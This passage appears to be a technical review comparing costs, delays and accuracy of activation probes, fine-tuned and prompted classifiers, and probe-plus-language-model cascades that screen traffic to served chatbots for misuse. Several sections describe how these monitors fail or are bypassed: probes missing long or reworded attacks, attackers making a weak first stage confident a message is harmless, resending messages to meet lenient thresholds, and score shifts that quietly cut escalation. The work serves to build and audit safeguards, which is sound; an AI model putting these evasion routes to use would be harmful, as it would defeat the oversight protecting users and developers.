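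The table below applies the formulas to a company that serves Llama-3.3-70B, using McKenzie and colleagues' estimates for the language models. The last column gives figures for a service that receives a billion tokens a day (a million messages of 1,000 tokens), assuming a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the served model's | Chip time per day |
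|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 16,384 | 0.00001% | 0.04 seconds |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% | 3 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 1.4% | 1.4 hours |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 11% | 11 hours |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55 billion | 39% | 38 hours |
| Second copy of Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 100% | 97 hours |

Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers of the same size need the same computation per token, but in practice prompting needs more because it takes a larger model to perform as well. In McKenzie and colleagues' ranking, the smallest fine-tuned model in the top group was Llama-3.1-8B, and the smallest prompted one was Gemma-3-27B, which needs more than three times the computation. Prompting also adds instructions to process. One of the team's sets of instructions runs to about 40 words, which would roughly triple the computation for the 23-token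 messages of Aya Redteaming unless the serving software reuses the computation for the instructions.

A company can avoid most of the cost of a large prompted judge by asking the served model about misuse at the end of the conversation it has already processed. McKenzie and colleagues point out this option but didn't test it, and they don't know how much accuracy it would lose. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative figures in which processing such a question adds 3% to the served model's computation.

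### Why the published savings range from 20 times to a million

| Study | Probe | Compared with | What the study counts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | One layer, linear or attention | Language models with 8 to 12 billion weights | Operations | About 1,000,000 times |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | All layers, linear | A model with 4 billion weights | Operations | About 21,000 times |
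| Kramár and colleagues | One layer, with a small neural network | Prompted Gemini models | Price of using the models through Google's interface | Over 10,000 times |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | One layer, linear | A fine-tuned model with about the same accuracy | Illustrative shares of the served model's cost | 20 times |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from the number of layers. A probe on a single layer of Gemma-3-27B would need about 10,800 operations per token, and the 4-billion-weight classifier needs roughly 740,000 times as many.

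Google's probe needs more computation than a linear one because it passes each activation through a small neural network with layers 100 units wide before pooling. The first of those layers has 100 weights for every number in the activation, so the probe needs at least 100 times as many operations as a linear probe on the same activations. For the language model, Google's ratio uses a price, which covers the provider's hardware, staff and profit as well as computation. Kramár and colleagues also treat Gemini 2.5 Pro's "thinking" tokens, the reasoning it writes before answering, as free, which understates its cost.

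The 20-fold saving is based on the illustrative 0.1% that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assign to a probe. That figure is thousands of times higher than the formula gives for one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so it probably far overstates the compute a probe needs.

All four comparisons exclude the cost of computing the activations. McKenzie and colleagues state this exclusion explicitly, and they also exclude the cost of training any of the classifiers.

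The cost of a text classifier isn't fixed either. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later rebuilt their classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 and improved the software around it, which cut its cost to a third of the Haiku 3.5 version's. A cost ratio between a probe and an older text classifier can therefore be off by a factor of three, even if the probe hasn't changed.

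### Long messages

The estimate of 2N operations leaves out some of the computation needed for each token to attend to the tokens before it. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate this extra computation at about 1.3 million operations per token for every token in the message. They ignore it because it adds less than 4% even for their longest texts, which have 4,000 tokens. At about 107,000 tokens, it would equal the 140 billion operations in the table, doubling the computation per token.

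A probe's cost per token stays the same however long the message is. This is less obvious for an attention-weighted probe, because each new token changes the share of the weight that every earlier token gets. Recomputing all the shares at every token would make the cost grow with the square of the length. Kramár and colleagues show that a running update avoids this. Suppose token n has the raw weight a = e^(q·x_n) and the value v_n = v·x_n. The probe stores the total weight so far, D, and the current weighted average, A, and updates them:

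1. D becomes D + a.
2. A becomes A + (a / D) × (v_n − A), using the new D.

This gives the same result as recomputing the whole average. The probe stores only two numbers per attention head, so it can score a reply after every token the model writes.

### Building a probe or a fine-tuned classifier

McKenzie and colleagues give the most detailed account of what training takes, and the probe's advantage there is small.

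| Step | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the synthetic texts with GPT-4o | About 3 hours | None of their own |
| Training a probe on stored activations | Up to 2 hours | One Nvidia A100 |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | About 2 hours | One Nvidia H100, a newer and faster chip |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-12B | About 3 hours | One H100 |
| Running a large prompted model on one dataset | Under 1 hour | One H100, or two for Llama-3.3-70B |

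The team also needed two H100s to run Llama-3.3-70B over the training texts and store its activations. A company that serves the model already has such machines. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments. Debugging cost the most for the fine-tuned classifiers, because the team tried larger machines for some of them. Training a single classifier is cheap with either method, and the difference in cost comes from the number of attempts needed to get a good one.

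Training many probes takes little extra compute because the developer can run the served model once, store the activations, and train every probe on them. Kramár and colleagues recommend this, and it let them train 100 probes of each kind. Choosing the best of the 100 on validation data typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with the median probe, while the best design beat the mean linear probe by 3.9 points.

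Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the opposite advice and compute activations afresh during training, probably because of the number of layers. McKenzie and colleagues' 8,000 synthetic texts average 99 tokens, so at two bytes per number, storing one layer of Llama-3.3-70B for the whole set takes about 13 gigabytes. Storing all 80 layers would take about a terabyte, and Anthropic's training set is far larger. Long training texts raise the cost even for a single layer, by a factor of 22 in Google's case.

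Published ratios also leave out the engineering work. A probe has to run inside the software that serves the model to live traffic. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for putting probes into production at Google, though they don't say how long it took. A separate text classifier needs its own servers, but a fault in it is less likely to disrupt the model that answers users.

A prompted classifier needs only instructions and some labelled examples to test them on, but the developer pays to run the language model on every message. Prompting is therefore cheapest for a service with little traffic or for a new threat.

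### What happens when the served model changes

A text classifier that checks users' messages needs no change when the company updates its chatbot. The company should at least retest one that checks replies, because the updated chatbot may write in a different style. An update is more likely to disrupt Anthropic's variant that retrains the served model's last layers, because that variant takes its input from the earlier layers of the model being replaced.

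Retraining a probe after a model update means running the new model over the labelled texts and fitting the probe's weights again. Tsatsos compared retrained probes with old probes applied unchanged, across eight pairs of a base model and a model derived from it. On XSTest, the retrained probes had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher. A developer could reasonably keep the old probe for a while if they reset its threshold, since Shire and Kim found that thresholds often fail after an update.

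Skipping the test altogether is riskier. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt's activation to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the old model and the new. The size of the turn didn't predict how the probe's AUROC changed, so measuring how far a model's activations have moved can't replace running labelled prompts through the probe.

All eight pairs share a base model. A new base model can have activations of a different length, and then the old probe's weights can't be applied. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers per token and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584. Even when the lengths match, the same position may not mean the same thing in both models.

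### Delay

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare how much delay each type of classifier adds. On incoming messages, a plain probe adds no noticeable delay, since it uses activations the model produces while reading the message. A small separate classifier can run in parallel with the served model and finish first, so it needn't delay the first word of the reply either. A suffix probe and the version with one retrained layer add some delay because the served model has to process the extra question, but this takes only a few milliseconds for a short suffix and a single message.

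A probe can score each token of a reply as the model writes it. A separate classifier can process each token only after the model has produced it, so it is always at least one step behind. Anthropic's text classifier checks the reply in batches of tokens and reuses its stored computation for the earlier part of the conversation, which reduces the computation it needs.

Prompted classifiers are the slowest when they write out reasoning before a verdict. Kramár and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Pro to its minimum of 128 thinking tokens, but it often wrote far more. At 100 tokens per second, 128 tokens would take 1.3 seconds, a delay users would notice if the company held back the reply until the verdict arrived. A prompted classifier that only compares the likelihoods of two short answers avoids most of this delay.

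### Running a second model just for its activations

A company that rents its chatbot through an interface that returns only text can still use a probe by running a small open model, often called a sidecar, alongside the chatbot. The sidecar processes every message without generating any text, and the company attaches the probe to the sidecar's activations.

This removes most of the saving in computation. Reading a message with Llama-3.1-8B takes 16 billion operations per token whether the last step is a probe or a fine-tuned head. The company can stop the sidecar at the layer the probe uses, which halves the computation if that is the middle layer. Fomin's probe on this model used the last layer, so the sidecar would have to run every layer.

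Fine-tuning seems the better choice at the same running cost, because it beat probing when McKenzie and colleagues tried both on Llama-3.1-8B. An even smaller sidecar would save money but probably lose more accuracy. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B needed about a quarter of the computation of the one on Llama-3.1-8B but scored 0.08 lower.

A sidecar makes more sense for a company that wants to detect many kinds of harm and change the list often. One pass through the model can supply any number of probes, and adding a probe for a new threat takes hours and doesn't affect the others. The sidecar also stays the same when the provider releases a new version of the chatbot, so the release doesn't require new thresholds for the probes.

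### The three kinds side by side

The running costs assume a served model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, and the probe column assumes that the company can use its activations.

| | Probe | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Labelled texts, up to 2 hours of training, changes to the serving software | Labelled texts, 2 to 3 hours of training per attempt, separate servers | Instructions and a labelled test set |
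| Running cost, as a share of the served model's | 0.00001% to 0.001% | 1.4% (1 billion weights) to 11% (8 billion) | 39% (27 billion) to 100% (70 billion), or about 3% if the served model judges its own conversation |
| Delay | None for a plain probe, milliseconds with a suffix | None on messages if run in parallel, at least one step on replies | As for fine-tuned, plus any time spent writing a verdict |
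| Access | The served model's activations | Text | Text, and token probabilities for a graded score |
| When the served model changes | Reset the threshold and retest, retrain for a new base model | Retest if it checks replies, retrain if it reuses the served model's layers | Retest if it checks replies or if the judge is the served model |

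## Does a cascade of probes and language models do better than either alone?

A cascade can usually match the accuracy of its language model with a fraction of the compute. In the four main published tests, cascades used from about 2 times to more than 10 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. Some were also more accurate than either of their parts, though often by a small or uncertain margin. These gains depend on the probe passing on the harmful messages, because the second classifier processes only the messages it receives from the probe.

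### Three ways to combine a probe with a second classifier

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every message and one that needs more on some of them. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones to slower layers. Designs for language models differ in which messages they escalate and how they use the two scores.

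Suppose a probe gives the student's Equifax question a score of 0.6, and a language model would give it 0.1.

- Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use one threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the question goes to the language model, whose score alone settles the matter, so the student gets an answer. The cascade treats everything below 0.2 as harmless.
- Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, say 0.2 and 0.9. Messages between them go to the language model. The probe decides the others by itself, so if it had given the question 0.95, the monitor would have flagged the student without a second opinion.
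- McKenzie and colleagues escalate a middle band and average the two scores. The question gets (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35, and the monitor compares that with its threshold for flagging.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combine the first and third designs in the system they tested on Anthropic's traffic. The probe escalates every exchange it scores above a single threshold, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a text classifier score that points towards harmless: if the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75.

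An upper threshold saves little compute on real traffic. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, few messages score near the top, so sending all of them to the second stage adds almost no compute. Many of them will be hard negatives, which most need a second look. The upper threshold saves more on a test set like Google's, where more than a third of the prompts are attacks, going by the listed sizes.

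According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, then judges the texts that are. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising harm, so this filter may hold up better on unfamiliar traffic. But it has to escalate at least the topic's share of traffic. That takes a manageable amount of compute for biology, and it would take much more for cyberattacks, because requests for help with them resemble ordinary coding requests, which are very common.

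### The cost formula

Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on a message, c2 the cost of running the second, and f the escalation rate. The expected cost per message is

c1 + f·c2.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measure the escalation rate on harmless messages only, since harmful ones are too rare to affect total compute. In their illustrative figures, a moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the served model, and a fully fine-tuned copy of that model uses 100%. Running the probe on every message and escalating 5% of them to the copy therefore uses 0.1 + 5 = 5.1%. A first stage with one retrained layer uses 4.25%, so the same escalation rate brings the total to 9.25%. The retrained layer is generally the better first stage, but if the total must stay below about 5%, it leaves little compute for escalation and the probe does better.

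The first stage runs on every message, so it can easily use more compute than the second. Before Anthropic used a probe for screening, it tested a cascade of two text classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of messages to it. If running the second classifier on one message takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33 units per message and the second averages 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the total, the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

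Replacing the first text classifier in the cascade with a probe removes 77% of the cascade's compute. The probe also escalated only 5.5% of production traffic, compared with 10% for the text classifier, which nearly halves the remaining compute. Together these changes explain the whole eightfold saving. On a scale where Anthropic's older pair of prompt and reply classifiers uses 100 units of compute, the cascade of text classifiers uses 27.8. Removing 77% leaves 6.4, and the lower escalation rate reduces that to 3.5, the published figure for the new system.

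The escalation rate in the formula should be a share of tokens, because a language model's cost depends on how much text it processes. If 1% of messages have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000, the long ones contain about 90% of all tokens. A cascade that escalated only the long messages would escalate 1% of messages but still cost about 90% as much as running the second stage on everything.

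### Four published results

| Study | First stage | Second stage | Share escalated | Saving over the second stage alone | Accuracy against the second stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Probe | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 2.5 times | Equal |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Moving-average probe or one retrained layer | Fully fine-tuned largest model | Under 10% | Over 10 times | No significant loss |
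| Kramár and colleagues | Probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% or 3% | 12 or 33 times | Lower error, with wide error bars |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Probe | Classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | About 14 times | Better on a fixed set of attacks |

Some of the savings and escalation rates were calculated with the cost formula, not reported in the studies. The accuracy column mixes measures, so it can't be used to rank the four systems.

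McKenzie and colleagues varied the escalated share from 10% to 100% and measured the mean AUROC over their six test sets. Most cascades matched the second stage alone with a third to a half of its computation. The exception was the strongest second stage, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. No cascade beat it, but cascades came close with much less computation. AUROC measures overall ranking, so these results are less informative about what a company could block.

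In the 2025 Anthropic test, the second stage was always the fully fine-tuned largest model. Both the probes and the retrained-layer version worked better as the first stage than small fine-tuned models at every budget. At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the largest model alone.

The cascade did worse at very high escalation thresholds, where it could fall below the first stage alone. This is because it has only one threshold, so a message that the probe scores just below it counts as harmless, however suspicious the message is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest adding the first stage's score to the second's, as Anthropic's later system does.

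### Google's three different figures

Kramár and colleagues describe the saving in three ways. In their summary figure, a cascade that defers to Flash 8% of the time has a lower error than either Flash or the probe. In an appendix, they put the deferral rate for the same point at about 3% of queries. In the introduction, they report a cascade with lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

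Google's probe costs almost nothing compared with Flash, so the cascade's cost as a share of Flash's is roughly the share of messages it escalates. Escalating 8% of messages would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all to Flash, and escalating 3% about a thirtieth, while a cost of one-fiftieth implies escalating about 2%. The one-fiftieth figure probably describes a different point on the cost curve, where the cascade already beats Flash but has not yet reached its lowest error. The 8% and 3% figures refer to the same point, so this can't explain why they differ. A cautious conclusion is that the cascade needed Flash for fewer than one message in ten.

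To find the best pairs of thresholds, the team starts with a policy that sends every message to the language model, Flash. It then reassigns messages to the probe one at a time from the two ends of the score range, always choosing the one that adds the least error per call saved. Some reassignments reduce the error, because the probe is right about some messages that Flash gets wrong. The error is therefore lowest when the cascade escalates only some messages, and escalating more increases it.

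The escalated messages must be the right ones for this to work. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. Sending a random 8% of messages to Flash would give

0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%,

which is hardly better than the probe. The cascade did better than 2.04% because the 8% came from the middle of the probe's range, where its mistakes are concentrated.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues point out that most of the confidence intervals on the cost curve overlap. They also chose the best point by its error on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it probably makes that point look a little better than it would on new data.

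The evidence is firmer that Flash made a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the team's cost estimates favoured Pro.

### Why two classifiers can beat the better one

A cascade can beat its second stage only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose a service gets a million messages, 100 of them harmful. A text classifier alone catches 80 of the harmful messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A probe placed in front of it escalates 95 of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones.

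| System | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 80 | 9,999 |
| Cascade, if the two make unrelated errors | 76 | 500 |
| Cascade, if the probe escalates every harmless message that the text classifier flags | 76 | 9,999 |

If the two classifiers make unrelated errors, the cascade loses four detections and avoids 95% of the false alarms. The developer can then lower the text classifier's threshold to recover more than the four lost detections, and still have far fewer false alarms than without the cascade. If both classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless messages, the cascade saves computation but is less accurate than the text classifier alone.

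Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades beat their strongest classifier. Their explanation is that, with a low enough escalation threshold, the first stage removes many more of the second stage's false positives than of its true positives.

The combinations McKenzie and colleagues tried also suggest that the probe and the language models make different errors. Their fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B was worse than the probe, yet averaging the two scores on the escalated messages beat the probe alone. Only the prompted Gemma-3-1B, with a mean AUROC of about 0.71, made the combination much worse than the probe, however. Averaging gives each score equal weight, so a classifier that ranks messages poorly adds a lot of noise.

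Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the differences more directly on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than a smaller text classifier's scores did. So when the Haiku-based classifier scored an attack low, the probe was less likely than the smaller classifier to score it low too.

This fits the results for the ensembles, which average two classifiers' raw scores on every exchange. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier greatly reduced the attack success rate. Adding the smaller text classifier instead helped only modestly, although it needs far more computation than the probe.

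In this comparison, the team chose the weight for each pair of classifiers by minimising successful attacks on the test set itself, which makes any ensemble look better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small because the team tuned only one number per pair against thousands of exchanges, and tuned the pair of text classifiers the same way. Equal weights, which need no tuning, were also close to the best for the ensembles that included a probe.

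The rank correlation has a narrower limitation. The team computed it only on attacks, so it can't show whether the probe and the text classifier raise false alarms on different harmless messages, which the table above depends on. The ensemble result is slightly better evidence on this point, since the team set every system to flag 0.1% of WildChat before comparing them.

### The system Anthropic tested on live traffic

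Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would therefore have led to about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only those the whole system flagged.

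The team says the system needs about 40 times less computation than its earlier single classifier, which was built on Claude Haiku 3.5. About a factor of three comes from the newer Haiku 4.5 classifier and better software, neither of which requires a cascade. The cascade contributes the remaining factor of about 14. With an escalation rate of 5.5%, the formula gives a factor of 18. Escalated exchanges may be longer than average, which would explain the difference.

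In an earlier test on the fixed collection of red-teaming exchanges, a similar cascade used 100 times less compute than the Haiku-based classifier alone and still stopped more attacks. A saving of that size implies that the cascade escalated about 1% of exchanges, compared with 5.5% in production. The team may have lowered the threshold for production to miss fewer attacks, or real traffic may push more exchanges over the threshold. In either case, the test overstated the saving in production several-fold.

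Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older cascade of two text classifiers had five in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the new system as the most robust they tested, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the older cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The results do support the weaker conclusion that replacing a text classifier with a probe didn't make the system noticeably easier to break.

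### What the second stage never processes

In the one-threshold design, the share of harmful messages that a cascade catches equals the share that the probe escalates times the share of those that the second stage flags. Even with a perfect second stage, the cascade can't catch more harmful messages than the probe escalates.

In the Google study, the plain attention probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 87.88% of the very long cyberattack prompts. A cascade that escalated only the attacks this probe flags by itself would catch at most 12.12% of them. The table shows what a cascade would catch with each probe under the same assumption.

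| First stage | Attacks escalated | Caught with a perfect second stage | Caught with Flash, if its misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Plain attention probe | 12.1% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe (maximum of rolling means) | 97.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| None, with Flash on every message | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |

With the attention probe in front, the cascade would catch at most 12% of these attacks, even though the language model alone catches 94%. The second stage's output would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy on the messages it received would look normal.

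A real cascade would do somewhat better than the second row, because a developer sets the threshold for escalating a message below the threshold for flagging it. But this probe gives long attacks and long harmless prompts nearly the same score, so a threshold low enough to escalate the attacks would also escalate most of the long harmless prompts, which take the most compute to process.

Kramár and colleagues avoided this failure by using the selected probe in their cascade. That probe missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had reworded, while Flash alone missed 21%. If most of the probe's misses also fall below the lower threshold, the cascade catches fewer reworded attacks than Flash does, even though its overall error is lower. They report only the cascade's overall error, which can hide such a loss.

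Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also warn that an attacker who makes the weak first stage confident that a message is harmless bypasses the strong one. A first stage that is only slightly less accurate on ordinary test data could therefore give an attacker a large advantage.

### Routing around the median

McKenzie and colleagues treated probe scores near the median as uncertain, and escalated the messages ranked closest to it. With a budget of 10%, these are the messages between the 45th and 55th percentiles. They chose the median over 0.5 because their probes mostly gave lower scores than the labels justified, so the probes weren't least reliable at 0.5. Escalating the middle scores worked more consistently than escalating the highest or lowest.

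This works because half the texts in the test sets are high-stakes, so the median score falls between the two groups, where a message is about equally likely to belong to either. When harmful messages are rare, the median is the score of a typical harmless message, and the messages in the band around it are not worth checking.

We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width. The probe's average AUROC of 0.916 then puts the harmful mean 1.95 standard deviations above the harmless one. The estimate also assumes a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and a budget that lets the second stage process 100,000.

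| Messages escalated | Harmful messages that reach the second stage |
|---|---|
| The 10% around the median | 1 or 2 |
| The 10% with the highest scores | 75 |

The cascade doesn't reduce false alarms either. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's 9,999 false alarms all lie in the top 1% of scores, far from the median, so they would never reach the second stage. A company that copied this design would pay for 100,000 language-model calls a day and get almost the same flags as from the probe alone.

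McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend median routing in a deployed system, but their result is still good evidence that the two kinds of classifier complement each other. The two- to threefold saving, however, is specific to balanced data. When harmful messages are rare, a cascade can escalate a much smaller share of messages and save more, as Anthropic's does.

### How shift changes the bill

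A shift that raises the probe's scores also raises the escalation rate, and the cost of the second stage rises in proportion. In Shire and Kim's worst case, replacing the served model raised the share of harmless messages above a fixed threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%. If messages above that threshold had been escalated to a prompted copy of the served model, the monitor's cost would have risen from about 1% of the served model's cost to about 15%. The company would also have immediately needed fifteen times as many machines for the second stage, or had to delay or skip some of the checks.

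A downward shift in first-stage scores is more dangerous than an upward one. More harmful messages pass below the threshold, while the second stage gets fewer messages, costs fall, and no user complains. Developers therefore have reason to investigate an unexplained fall in the escalation rate as urgently as a rise.

One way to control the cost is to escalate a fixed share of traffic, such as the 5% of recent messages with the highest scores, rather than every message above a fixed score. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a deployed monitor could do this by keeping track of its last few thousand scores. However, when many unusual but harmless messages arrive together, for example after the launch of a coding product, they can fill the quota and push out harmful messages that the cascade would otherwise have escalated. A fixed threshold would still escalate those harmful messages, but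 the cost would rise because it would escalate the harmless ones too.

The overall escalation rate can also look normal while the probe fails on one kind of message. The plain attention probe flagged none of Google's very long harmless prompts and few of the long attacks. If such prompts were 1% of a service's messages, this would hardly change the overall rate. A developer who tracked long prompts separately would see that the probe escalated almost none of them. It is also useful to track the rate by language, product and number of turns.

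### Auditing what the probe clears

The most direct way to check the first stage is to have the second stage review a random sample of the messages the first stage clears. Suppose the probe escalates 55,000 of a million messages a day and misses 20 of the 100 harmful ones. Auditing 1% of the remaining 945,000 adds 9,450 messages to the second stage's daily workload, an increase of 17%.

On average, that sample contains one of the 20 missed harmful messages every five days. If the second stage has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 47 false alarms in that time, which people have to review to find the real one. Random audits are therefore too weak to measure an ordinary miss rate when harmful messages are rare. They are much better at catching a sudden large failure. If someone found a disguise that the probe always cleared and sent 5,000 such messages in a day, the audit would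 pick up about 50 of them.

A developer can learn more from the same audit budget by auditing some kinds of message more heavily, such as long prompts, rare languages and traffic from new products. For a known kind of shift, testing the probe on stored examples works even better. Running 200 known attacks embedded in long code through the probe would show within minutes whether it escalates 12% of them or 97%, without waiting for a real attack. Anthropic did something similar when it set the first threshold of its text-classifier cascade so that the vast majority of known attacks would cross it. Stored examples can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought of, so some purely random audits are still useful.

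Kramár and colleagues note that switching at random between two pairs of thresholds gives a developer finer control over cost, but lets an attacker resend a message until it meets the more lenient pair. They point out that the lowest-error point on their curve always corresponds to one fixed pair, so it needs no randomness. Random audits don't create this opening, because they only add checks. Each time an attacker resends a message that the probe clears, there is another chance that the second stage will catch it.
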